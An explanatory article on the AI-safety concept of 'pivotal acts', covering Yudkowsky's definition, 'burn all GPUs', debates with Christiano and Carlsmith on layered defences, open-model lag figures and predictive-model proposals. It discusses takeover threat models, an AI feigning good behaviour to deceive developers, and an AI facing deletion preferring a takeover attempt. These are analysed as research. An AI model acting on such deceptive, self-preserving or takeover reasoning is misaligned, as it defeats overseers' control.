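# Pivotal acts and the unpredictable side effects of drastic interventions made with AI

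## What a pivotal act is

A pivotal act is a single action that greatly and lastingly raises the chance that humanity avoids a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI). In most versions, a powerful AI carries out the act on its operators' behalf. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how advanced AI could go wrong. Yudkowsky described it in 2015 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Researchers have since argued about whether anyone should attempt such an act and whether anyone could predict its other effects.

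One example in Arbital's *Pivotal act* involves an AI that can build machinery out of individual molecules but cannot model human minds in much detail. Its operators tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible, and the AI finds a way to do this without simulating whole brains as test cases. The operators then scan fifty researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, so the copies do a century of thinking in under four days.

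After the uploading, the fifty people still have to work out how to make a very capable AI safe, and they may fail. Yudkowsky counts the uploading as pivotal because it gives them practically unlimited time to work on the problem, which completely changes the best strategy. Without it, they would be in a race, thinking at the same speed as everyone else, with little time to check their work.

### Some terms

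The fifty researchers face the problem of alignment. An AI is aligned if it does what its operators intend and misaligned if it pursues something else. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes the usual worry that a misaligned AI capable of dominating humanity may take away humanity's control of the future. The paper adds that an aligned AI of that strength is also dangerous, because the people who command it could have far more power than any present technology gives.

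Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. OpenAI defines it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Axios reports that by September 2026, OpenAI's leaders and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were openly talking about its arrival. Superintelligence is a stage beyond AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), defines it as an intellect far better than humans in virtually every field that matters. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more intuitive definition: a system more capable than a large organisation of people.

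The brain-scanning machine is an example of a task AI, an AI built to carry out one limited job for its operators rather than pursue open-ended goals. A side effect is a change that an action causes but that wasn't part of its purpose. A task AI is appealing because it might do one enormous thing without otherwise changing the world. On Arbital, Yudkowsky says the central question about limited AI is which act is big enough to matter but can be done by a limited AI that is much safer to build. He thinks this is hard to answer because most interesting tasks seem to need general intelligence. Perfectly safe machines that can do nothing pivotal, such as Google Maps, are easy to find.

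### The definition and its guard

Arbital defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The extremely long horizon separates events that permanently change the future from disasters that humanity can recover from. If all driverless cars malfunctioned on the same day and ran down pedestrians, the result would be horrific, but humanity would recover, and the difference a billion years later would be slight. If an AI turned everything within reach into paperclips, the loss would be permanent. Yudkowsky calls events of the second kind existential catastrophes.

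"Pivotal" originally applied to any event that decided or drastically changed the outcome, whether it saved the world or destroyed it. Destroying the world looks much easier than saving it, so the question "how hard is the easiest pivotal act?" had two very different answers depending on whether disasters counted. In November 2021 a contributor to the forum LessWrong who had run into this problem revised the definition with Yudkowsky's agreement. Since then the term has covered only good events, those that win outright or drastically raise the probability of winning. The revised text attributes this usage to "AI alignment researchers", though a sceptical LessWrong reader guessed that the phrase referred to about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office.

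The page therefore contains two standards, and an act can meet one but not the other. The first is that the act makes a large difference in a billion years, which depends on how things turn out. The second is that it drastically raises the odds, which people can at least try to judge beforehand, so anyone planning an act has to use this one. The fifty researchers meet the second standard on the day they start work, but they meet the first only if they succeed.

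Yudkowsky calls the term "guarded" because people will want to stretch it and shouldn't. He is concerned about backers who, when shown that their project matters less than they thought, look for a chain of events that makes it "relevant" after all. His example is a funder who fears that advanced AI could wipe out humanity and offers grants for "AI safety". An applicant would rather write about driverless lorries and unemployment, because he knows he can finish that paper. So he argues that unemployment slows economic growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile to one another, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Each step might be true, but lorry drivers' jobs are only one of a great many influences on world growth, so the paper would have almost no effect on the chance of an arms race.

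A second example, closer to real research, is an AI sealed so tightly that it can only confirm that certain theorems, chosen in advance, have proofs. Its operators throw the proofs away. The device is "relevant" because mathematics is useful for alignment research, but it would be one contributor among many to mathematics as a whole, and it would leave the danger from AI unchanged. Yudkowsky adds that MIRI would treat the device as a priority if someone thought of a use for it that does transform the situation.

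Yudkowsky makes the same point about AI products with a deck of cards. Aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for fatal, and the dealing stops at the first ace. Chess programs, trading systems and voice assistants are low cards, and an ace will still come however many of them are dealt first. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, as uploading the fifty researchers would be. Cards that slow the dealing by 1% or raise the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% are not pivotal, although he calls the second kind highly desirable.

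The definition excludes the 51% card, even though one percentage point of survival is worth about eighty million lives in expectation, given a population of some eight billion. Yudkowsky places the threshold somewhere between a gain of one point and a gain of eighty, but doesn't say where. He concedes that nobody would need the category if there were solid numbers for how each project changes the odds. He thinks such numbers are unlikely, so the threshold replaces a calculation that no one can do.

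### Which acts qualify

Arbital lists curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous open problem in mathematics) and making a billion dollars on the stock market as examples that are not pivotal. Its pivotal examples include a task AI that uploads people and one that prevents every hostile superintelligence from arising, preferably for a limited time and with acceptable collateral damage. An AI that designs nanotechnology also qualifies if its operators can go straight from there to one of the other pivotal examples.

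An act counts as pivotal if its direct effects, compared with what would have happened without it, are enough on their own to change how the contest over AI is likely to end. A cure for cancer would not change that. The brain-scanning machine would produce uploads when there would otherwise be none, and Yudkowsky thinks this alone could make the difference between a future that achieves nearly all of its possible value and one that achieves nearly none.

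Three of the cases concern human intelligence. An expensive treatment that adds the equivalent of five IQ points, and works unreliably on people who are already very clever, is not pivotal. A widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to at least the equivalent of IQ 120 is borderline. Enhancement that makes the best enhanced people significantly smarter than the smartest unenhanced ones is a potential pivotal act. Yudkowsky doesn't explain these classifications, but they presumably depend on who would solve alignment. The gene therapy would add many more able people of a kind the world already has, while only the strongest treatment would produce researchers smarter than any now alive.

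The other borderline case is a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies. The page again gives no reason, but a plausible one is that the government's protection might be temporary. It might hold back every dangerous AI project for as long as it lasted and its monitoring worked, but still not know how to build a safe one when that time ended.

Raemon (2022), in the LessWrong post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, complained that people were using the term for anything that postpones AGI by a few years or decades. One commenter refined this point, saying that a six-year delay can be pivotal only if it comes with a second plan that needs six years to reach safety, or if the people causing the delay can extend it for as long as the work takes. Another commenter had raised this with people who proposed a delay alone, and said they seemed not to have realized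 that a second part was needed.

### How common use narrowed

Raemon first heard people discussing the term "pivotal act" in 2020. It spread quickly after MIRI published a series of conversations on alignment in 2021, and Raemon thinks that most people picked it up from context without reading the definition. The meaning they picked up was narrower than the defined one. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Andrew Critch (2022) describes an argument he had heard from dozens of people, that the first team to build safe AGI should use it to shut down every other AGI project by force. He writes that some were joking but at least a dozen were serious. In late 2023, Johannes Mayer (2023) complained in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* that many people took the term to mean some dystopian version of using AGI to take over the world.

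*What are "pivotal acts"?*, on the introductory website AISafety.info, notes that the term's meaning has shifted. It says the term typically means a unilateral act, done with powerful AI, that aims to significantly reduce the risk from AI, usually by delaying AI progress or limiting who can build dangerous systems. Its example is an AI that systematically destroys important computing hardware, which is similar to the stock example "burn all GPUs" (the chips that train AI models).

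This narrow sense is not simply a special case of Yudkowsky's. Uploading the fifty researchers is pivotal in his sense but shuts nobody down, and shutting everyone down may not be pivotal. In the discussion under Critch's post, a defender of pivotal acts granted that melting all the chips would not qualify unless something also prevented people from making new ones. One reader of Raemon's post blamed the phrase itself, saying that it sounds like something a journalist might make up and invites exaggeration. The reader's alternative, "gigayear benefit", has not caught on.

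### Four questions in one term

Much of the argument about pivotal acts is hard to follow because the term combines four questions: how large the act is, whether it coerces anyone, whether one actor does it alone, and whether an AI carries it out. The answers vary independently, as a few of the cases show.

| Act | Large enough? | Coercive? | One actor? | Done by an AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A task AI uploads fifty researchers | Yes | No, if they consent | Yes | Yes |
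| Enhancement produces people smarter than anyone now alive | Yes | No, if they consent | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| An AI company uses AGI to destroy all rivals' hardware | Only if rivals cannot rebuild | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A world government monitors dangerous technology | Borderline | Yes, through law | No, if states form it jointly | Not necessarily |

Coercion is a matter of degree. Critch counts an act as forcible if it violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. His examples include hacking into competitors' systems to destroy their data, using tiny robots to break AI hardware without directly hurting anyone, and running an AI-written mass media campaign to get competitors shut down by legal means. Many people would distinguish the media campaign from sabotage. A commenter under the post did, suggesting that AI-driven propaganda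 might succeed without making enemies of the world's governments.

The size of an act also doesn't depend on how many actors carry it out. The same discussion distinguishes a unilateral pivotal act from a multilateral one, in which the major governments together put an effective stop to dangerous AI. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch goes further and asks whether many institutions could bring about the whole change in parts, as a "pivotal process". He wants humanity to be able to forcibly destroy hardware in an emergency, when an AI may be running out of control, but he objects to AI companies doing the planning for it.

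The role of AI is the least settled of the four. According to AISafety.info, Yudkowsky has stressed that he meant an act that uses powerful AI, so an attack by people on a single laboratory would not qualify, though it might as the term is commonly used. Arbital's list includes human intelligence enhancement as a separate entry from the task AI, so the page, read literally, allows a pivotal act without AI. Whether AI is involved matters for side effects because a medical programme and a superhuman machine go wrong in different ways.

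### The complaint about the term

One commenter on Raemon's post wanted to drop the term "pivotal act", even in its strict sense, partly because it splits a continuous range of actions in two where there is no natural boundary. People then define "strong" AI systems as those able to perform pivotal acts and "weak" ones as the rest, and go on to sort tools for inspecting AI by which kind of system they work on. The labels end up replacing quantities that vary smoothly.

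The commenter's larger worry was that the term leads people to think up heroic acts, which are mostly not what makes complex systems safer. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe by intervening at many points and layering defences, so that one failure doesn't set off the next. The commenter granted that a SWAT team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by bursting into the control room and safely stopping the reactor, but most of the safety of power stations comes from other measures. On this view, the pivotal act replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve. The commenter challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years.

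A defender of the term thought the challenge weak, arguing that AGI is new and that its effects will depend on facts about computers and engineers, not on how unrelated events went in the past. The defender also thought the rule about heroism so general that it would give no warning in the one situation where it failed. For this defender, the term's whole purpose was to be concrete. Naming a specific act forces people to plan and to face unpleasant trade-offs, whereas people who talk only of helping in some general way can feel hopeful without any reasoning to support it. This argument applies Yudkowsky's complaint about "relevance" in grant proposals to strategy.

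The defender has the stronger argument on history, because a lack of precedents is weak evidence about an unprecedented technology. The power station comparison is harder to dismiss. The commenter claimed that most safety comes from sources other than heroism, not that heroism always fails, and no definition can settle whether AI resembles a power station in that respect. The two sides also disagreed less than they seemed to. A third participant observed that many plans sound helpful but, even combined, would not end the period of acute danger, and said that anyone who dislikes the pivotal-act frame should drop the term rather than weaken its meaning. The commenter agreed that it is worth asking what safe outcome any plan implies, but still rejected the term's underlying assumption that many small changes generally don't add up.

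## The argument that one decisive act is needed

Yudkowsky made the best-known case for a pivotal act in June 2022, in a long list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. He describes the list as poorly organised, and the points about pivotal acts sit among many others. Put in order, they form this argument:

1. About two years after one group becomes able to destroy the world with AI, five others will be able to do it too. Chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so groups with less and less computing power reach the same point.
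2. If all the powerful groups hold back, they only postpone this. They remove the danger only if progress in hardware and software stops completely, all over the world.
3. An AI that is safe because it is weak doesn't stop the other groups.
4. So, while only one or a few groups have AGI, they must use one that is powerful enough to prevent anybody else from building the AI that destroys the world.
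5. That AGI has to work the first time, because a misaligned AI of that strength would kill everyone and nobody could try again.

Yudkowsky had given a similar timetable in September 2021, in the first of the conversations that MIRI published. He and Richard Ngo, a more hopeful AI researcher, discussed which AI systems people would need to align. Yudkowsky expected that, in the best case, very few groups would have AGI for the first three months to two years. After that, he thought, too many would have code that would destroy the world once somebody turned up its intelligence.

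Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible, even though it must succeed the first time. He says that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple methods that turn out to work. But he argues that scientists normally find such methods by failing many times. Operators can learn from weaker systems, but he expects some problems, such as an AI behaving well to deceive its programmers, to appear only at dangerous levels of ability. Operators also can't train an AI for the pivotal act by letting it fail at the real task a thousand times.

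He would accept an AGI that carries out the act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in building one that isn't almost certain to kill everyone. The act would then remove the time limit on later, more ambitious work, but developers would still have to align the AI that performs it before the deadline and on the first attempt.

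### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's usual example of a sufficiently powerful act is "burn all GPUs". In the version he gave Ngo, an AI builds self-replicating microscopic machines that spread through the open air, melt every GPU, and do nothing else.

He says he doesn't advocate this, and that it would be a bad choice even for someone who had the AI. The machines would have to find chips in an enormously complicated environment, and the operators would have to handle each complication correctly. He uses the example to show roughly how much power an act needs, and calls it a mild overestimate. If it weren't an overestimate, he adds, burning all GPUs would be the least powerful act that works, and he could no longer deny proposing it.

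Yudkowsky also uses the example to test ideas about alignment, asking how each idea would help someone align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. He finds that many clever-sounding ideas fail immediately, either because they apply only to systems too weak to do this or because a system strong enough to do it would no longer be easy to align.

He told Ngo that he had a different act in mind, for which an AI would be easier to align. He didn't name it because it too lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people can respectably propose. This makes the argument harder to check, because the difficulty of the whole problem depends on the easiest act that would work, and outsiders can't judge how much power that act takes if the best candidate is secret.

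### Why a weak AI would not be enough

Yudkowsky says that nobody has found a "pivotal weak act" because there isn't one. Such an act would need an AI too weak to be dangerous even if nobody controlled it, yet strong enough to prevent every other AGI from destroying the world a year later. It would also have to be something people can't already do without AI. People who want to stop AI projects now face opponents who are about as capable as they are and don't want to stop. To overcome them, they need an AI that can find strategies they were nowhere near finding themselves, and he thinks such an AI is dangerous. He thinks milder projects, such as having GPT-4 post well-sourced arguments on Twitter to improve public debate, would be "cool" but wouldn't stop anyone.

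This reasoning is strongest where the obstacle is a lack of ideas. It is weaker where people know what to do but lack the labour, money or agreement to do it, because a fairly weak AI might supply a great deal of ordinary labour. The case for gradual defence depends on whether many such contributions could add up to safety.

Yudkowsky uses cars to explain why the ability itself is dangerous. Nobody can build a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones, because the skills are practically the same. Builders can only hope for a system that can drive blue cars but refuses to. Likewise, an AI that burns GPUs must be able to build tiny machines that operate throughout the world, and its operators permit it to. It could use the same skill to build machines that kill people. He compares running such an AI to running a nuclear reactor core, which melts down unless its designers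 have built in the right properties and its operators maintain them.

Ngo thought that an AI might have some of these abilities without the others. In his conversation with Yudkowsky, he suggested that an AI trained only to prove theorems could far surpass human mathematicians without having any goals in the outside world. He cited GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could do some reasoning without pursuing much of anything. He also argued that evolution had hardly optimised human brains for science, so an AI with Einstein's ability at science should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world.

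Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He thought a shallow system trained on huge numbers of proofs might save the world if aliens promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a computer-checkable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory. He said a pivotal act that needed only theorems would immediately become the obvious thing to work on. But he knew of no such act, and he didn't think solving alignment was like proving one theorem. He also thought Ngo underestimated how much theorem-proving has in common with manipulating people, since humans do both with the same general abilities.

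When Ngo asked what these skills have in common, Yudkowsky replied that he had not had much luck explaining it to anyone. The disagreement rests on a claim about intelligence that he could support only indirectly. His best evidence was that GPT-3 had turned out more general than the economist Robin Hanson, an earlier opponent, had expected. That supports the idea that skills come together, but it doesn't show that a drive to act on the world comes with them, which was Ngo's point.

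### The candidate acts

Ngo proposed the more direct act of having an AI make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this was among the more dangerous options, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. He hoped to get by with an AI that only engineers microscopic machines, which he thought would still be lethally dangerous, but less so. He also thought that anyone who could safely run the alignment-solving AI should be able to do some easier pivotal act first.

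Uploading researchers fits that preference. The hard part is designing the scanner without modelling human minds in detail. A commenter under Critch's post on pivotal-act intentions suggested having the AI build a general machine for uploading living tissue, which people would then test on increasingly complex animals before using it on humans, without further help from the AI. Another forum commenter doubted that this would come in time, because uploading probably requires experiments on human brains and an AI might become dangerous well before anyone had the data to run a person. A scan could also lose something that matters, and an upload with slightly altered motives would be hard to recognise and would think 10,000 times faster than the people checking it.

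Raising human intelligence may need no AGI, or only one that can work out the effects of changes to genes or brains. It leaves people in charge of the hard thinking, but it is slow unless it works on adults, and two years is very little time to develop a treatment, test it and let the patients do their research. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, a post on LessWrong, describes a fictional programme that gives each new version of its treatment to only a quarter of the participants, in case it has unnoticed side effects. The treatment makes the participants smarter, but it also changes their values, which a test of ability wouldn't detect.

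Disabling hardware requires the least from later researchers but the most from the AI, which must find the chips, tell them from everything else, destroy them and then stop. If it misses a large stock, or if people rebuild the factories, the delay soon ends. If the machines don't stop, the operators have released a self-replicating device into the atmosphere. Critch suggested keeping hardware-destroying weapons for emergencies, which would not require an AGI. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded obviously impossible in real life, and suggested that its supporters first get a ban on gain-of-function research (experiments that make pathogens more dangerous), which he thought would be vastly simpler.

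All of these acts also require the AI to leave the rest of the world mostly alone, and researchers have tried to make that requirement precise with impact measures.

### How quickly others catch up

The argument depends on rivals being close behind the leader. Researchers can't yet measure that gap for AGI, but they can for present systems. Much of the data concerns open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so nobody can withdraw a level of ability once an open model has reached it.

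Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier figure, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Epoch scores models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open model passes if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of resampled comparisons. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag is six months. The average difference was 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

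The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. This is probably because some developers of open models train towards the public tests. The post suggests that the gap is even larger on real work. However, some of the private tests have flaws that favour closed models, so ten months may overstate the gap in the abilities they measure.

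Skill at hacking is closer to what Yudkowsky has in mind. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested one of the same models, GLM-5.2, and judged it still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American ones. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, its successor GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on hacking. A model that far behind can still do serious damage. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each.

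The leading companies catch up with one another faster. GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for about a year after March 2023, and Epoch AI found that no later model had led for much more than three months. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, an article in The Decoder, reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four months to fourteen. It also found in 2025 that the best open models an individual could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

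These figures fit Yudkowsky's window of three months to two years, and they make it doubtful that a leader could count on many years without a rival catching up. But they cover only gaps that followers have already closed, so they don't show how long open models will take to match today's best closed model. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

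A leader with AGI could also be further ahead than the figures suggest. Companies don't always release their most capable models, so the public record may understate their lead. Followers can learn from the outputs of a released model, but not from those of a secret one. And if an AI speeds up its owner's research, a four-month lag could come to mean a much larger difference in ability. A leader in that position might have enough power to act, but would have to do so with an AI that no outsider had examined.

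The measurements aren't evidence for or against the other half of the claim, that at least one of the followers would destroy the world. Whether one would depends on how hard alignment is, how careful the followers are, and whether the leader's stronger AI could contain weaker ones.

### Whether the act would buy enough time

*Shutting down all competing AI projects* argues that even if the act works and no outside rival remains, the people in charge might still feel forced to hurry. Its scenario generously assumes that a group of people with enhanced intelligence launches a limited AI that uploads them, removes every outside threat for good and keeps them all sane. They plan to take as long as they need to study a popular design for a "Sovereign AI", which would act on the world by its own judgement. A majority can vote to launch the design, or to take away the vote of anyone whom the treatment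 has harmed.

The newest and cleverest members then realise that their treatment has changed their values. They will lose their votes if the others find out, so their only chance to influence the final AI is to launch it soon. They are probably persuasive, since people selected for their ability to develop important new ideas tend to be good at arguing for them. They might even win the vote by warning, truthfully, that further enhancement could produce minds with alien values.

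The design may have a flaw that nobody has had time to find. The post's example is a version of coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. This version uses a simulated parliament, which gives a great deal of extra influence to people who want to hurt others. The proposal was well known, yet the flaw went unnoticed for years. People who are good at making an AI follow a specification may not be good at noticing that the specification is wrong.

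The story is complicated, but it doesn't depend on enhancement. Ordinary voters could control the limited AI and be able to launch a Sovereign AI with a two-thirds majority. If the majority in favor of launching shrinks every year, it has a reason to launch before it falls below two-thirds.

One reader replied that an act that doesn't provide ample time isn't pivotal by definition, but accepted a correction based on Arbital's uploading example. A better reply is that the group is still far better off than in a race with the whole world. The post's author accepts that the limited AI greatly raises the chance of success, and concludes that people should start looking for flaws in proposed goals now. The case for an act therefore still stands, but the length of the reprieve depends on how the winners govern themselves, which even a very skilled AI can't settle for them.

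### Whether anyone could carry it out

The most detailed doubts about feasibility came from a commenter on Critch's post who had built hardware and software. In the commenter's experience, finding a solution had probably taken less than 1% of the effort, and the rest went into building it, discovering that it didn't work, and trying again. A superintelligence could find solutions faster, but it would still need parts, factories and people.

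Machines that melt GPUs would need their own power supplies and processors, and building them would require other machines. Even standard components took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive before the chip shortage, and some took a year during it. The project would cost billions of dollars, contractors would make wiring mistakes, and technicians would tell outsiders about the work. Competitors or a government would notice long before the machines were ready.

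The commenter thought a purely digital attack would do no better. Some rivals would have computers not connected to the internet, and many would have spare chips in storage and backups elsewhere. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, had one well-understood target and probably two states behind it, yet the commenter estimated that it destroyed perhaps 10% of the centrifuges.

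Yudkowsky answers such doubts by arguing that an AI could start from biology instead of factories. It could order proteins from firms that make them from emailed DNA sequences, and persuade or pay someone to mix them. The mixture would assemble itself into a first tiny factory, which would build the rest. He describes this as a way for an AI to kill everyone, but an obedient AI could take the same route. He cites AlphaFold 2, which learned to predict the shapes of proteins, in reply to those who doubted that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold.

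AlphaFold 2 supports the argument less than it seems to, because it learned from many protein structures that laboratories had already measured, and nobody has comparable data on working microscopic factories. The two sides disagree about how far thought can replace trial and error, and nobody has tested this with a system as capable as the argument requires. Present evidence better supports the commenter's account of engineering, though that account describes engineering by people.

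The objection also applies to a hostile AI. The commenter didn't doubt that a superintelligence could eventually take over the world, only that it could do so without years of construction first. If those delays are long, the world has more warning than Yudkowsky allows, and a sudden act is less urgent. But the delays would harm the operators more, because they have to finish before any rival builds a dangerous AI, while a hostile AI that nobody has noticed can take its time.

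The commenter was surprised that a community so quick to call regulation unrealistic so rarely questioned whether pivotal acts were realistic. If no pivotal act is feasible, the first three steps of Yudkowsky's argument still hold. The only way out they leave is the exception in the second step, a complete halt to progress in hardware and software. In 2022 he treated that as unachievable, but MIRI later came to support a treaty to bring about a halt.

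## The argument that many smaller defences are enough

Yudkowsky's case for a single act assumes that ordinary contributions to safety don't add up to a safe world. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, answered him the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He called the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided" and argued that AI can greatly reduce the danger without any single decisive act.

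He accepts much of Yudkowsky's case. He agrees that powerful AI may well take control from humanity for good, possibly in an abrupt coup, and that alignment has to work on the first critical try. But he thinks people can learn a lot from experiments and failures before that try, and that AI will help them.

### How the defences would add up

Christiano expects AI to improve itself by doing research much as people do, and to get better at it gradually. An AI that can build microscopic weapons would therefore arrive after other AI systems that are almost as capable. He thinks those earlier systems will already have either killed people by more ordinary means or transformed human science and technology. He also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities until it was ready to strike, because developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, which selects against systems that hold back.

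If the earlier systems are aligned, they can do alignment research and show doubters that unaligned AI is dangerous. They can also use up what he calls "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For example, an AI that broke into a badly secured data centre could run thousands of copies of itself there. If other AI systems have already found and closed the security hole, a hostile AI that arrives later has one fewer opportunity to exploit.

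Christiano expects that AI will be able to greatly speed up alignment research by the time it can double the pace of AI research as a whole. People would still have to check the results, but he thinks checking is much easier than inventing in almost every field. Yudkowsky doubts that people could verify the plans of an AI strong enough for a pivotal act.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he wants people to try extremely hard to use AI labour to improve civilisation's capacity to handle the alignment problem. In his simplest model, a developer has a capability frontier (the most powerful system it has built) and a safety range (the level of ability it knows how to make safe). The frontier must stay within the range all the way to superintelligence. More capable AI helps push the frontier forward, and safe AI helps extend the range.

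The plan fails if the capability frontier moves faster than the safety range for long enough. If the range starts ten units ahead and grows by two units a month while the frontier grows by three, the developer loses control after ten months, even though safety research has advanced every month. Critics of Carlsmith see no reason to expect AI to be as useful for safety as for capabilities, and they think commercial incentives favour capabilities.

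Other supporters of gradual defence rely more on containment. In an October 2022 discussion under *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?*, a commenter expected that even if anyone could train a dangerous AGI on a home computer, governments and companies would keep a sizable lead over individuals. They would use their stronger AI against the weaker one by denying it resources and exposing its plans. This is more likely to work if intelligence alone isn't enough to take over the world. The commenter cited nuclear non-proliferation and American controls on chip exports as evidence that governments can manage dangerous technologies, but admitted that gain-of-function research was a strong counterexample.

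Deterrence is probably the weakest of these defences. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI which expects its developers to delete it may prefer a small chance of taking over to certain defeat. The threat of punishment gives such an AI no further reason to hold back. But an AI that attacks too early will probably fail, and people will learn from the attempt.

*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* compares the combined defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each layer has holes, but together the layers work as long as the holes don't line up. The essay also predicts no clear interval between the arrival of AI that can do expert research by itself and the large-scale deployment of powerful AI agents. This undermines plans for a pivotal act at a single "AGI moment", but it also weakens Carlsmith's strategy, because developers won't get a quiet period in which AI researchers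 can finish the safety work.

### What could stop this from working

Christiano concedes several points that make gradual defence look fragile. He thinks AI could go from having a large effect on the world to making it unrecognisable within years, or possibly months. Companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failures won't force them to solve it. Even if everyone agreed about the danger, he thinks there is a good chance the world would respond in a completely unproductive way. In 2019 he put the odds that humanity would rise to such a challenge at about even, and the response to COVID made him more pessimistic.

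He therefore thinks the institutions are the harder part. The science can proceed by trial and error, but somebody has to pay for it and apply the results, and there is no guarantee that anyone will. He still gives a successful policy change, such as restrictions on powerful computers, a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives to humanity surviving at all.

Another weakness of the Swiss cheese comparison is that AI defences could easily share a fault, and layers that fail for the same reason are much less safe than independent ones. If one company's model writes the code, reviews it and monitors the network, an error in that model's training may open a hole in every layer at once.

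### A warning from an AI that only predicts

Some researchers have looked for ways to get this kind of help from an AI without giving it goals. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of the text that people will collect from the internet. A user can "condition" the model by giving it an observation and asking what else someone would see if that observation were real. For example, given a document showing that a researcher has started a project, a good enough model could predict what the results will be after a year.

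The paper lists several ways such a model could reduce the danger from AI. Its main example is predicting alignment research that humans would eventually have done themselves. The model could also work out which arguments would persuade other developers to slow down, help design technology for brain emulation, or earn money for safety work.

Developers could also use the model to get a warning before they release a new AGI, by asking it what cameras around the world would show afterwards. They couldn't trust a reassuring answer, because an AI that had taken over might control what the cameras show. But Hubinger and colleagues think developers could probably trust a prediction that the world will be in ruins, and that this might convince them not to release the AGI. The test would miss any AI that could keep the footage looking normal after taking over. The researchers are unsure how much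 danger that leaves, but suggest that the test could catch a lot of it.

This sounds like the "pivotal weak act" that Yudkowsky says doesn't exist. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes a passage in which he says the AI would have to be "passively safe" and still stop every other AGI.

The predictive model isn't passively safe, though it might be safer than most because it doesn't act on the world. The greatest danger the paper describes is that a model might predict the output of a malign superintelligence, which could manipulate whoever reads it. Asking about the aftermath of a takeover makes this more likely. Developers could limit the risk by asking only whether people are still alive, but they would also have to stop everyone else from asking broader questions. In one of the paper's examples, a team member asks about their future great-grandchildren out of curiosity and is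 exposed to manipulative text.

The warning fails more clearly at stopping other AGIs. It concerns only the AGI that somebody decides to test, and it works only if the people in charge believe it. Less careful developers might never test theirs, or might continue despite a warning. A prediction of ruin could perhaps persuade governments to halt all such projects. That would make the prediction enormously important, but the governments would still have to stop the projects. So the proposal is a useful weak act, but it does not refute Yudkowsky's claim that no *pivotal* weak act exists.

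Hubinger and colleagues find it more realistic that developers would put each improved model to work on all these tasks as it arrives than that they would rely on a single act. An early model might imitate one researcher who is always well rested and in a good mood, which would already make it more productive than the real person. Asking too much of a model makes it more likely to produce the output of a predicted superintelligence, but if developers ask for too little, another group may cause a catastrophe first. The same models would also help people who want to build AGI sooner.

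The proposal also fits AI less well now than it did in 2023. A commenter under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* observes that language models no longer just imitate human text. Developers also train them heavily to succeed at tasks, so nobody can assume that a leading model is only predicting text.

### AI systems that do alignment research

Researchers have started to test whether AI can do some alignment work itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known problems to fix, including deception, power seeking and compliance with "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's refusals). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, made by Anthropic, where two of the three researchers work.

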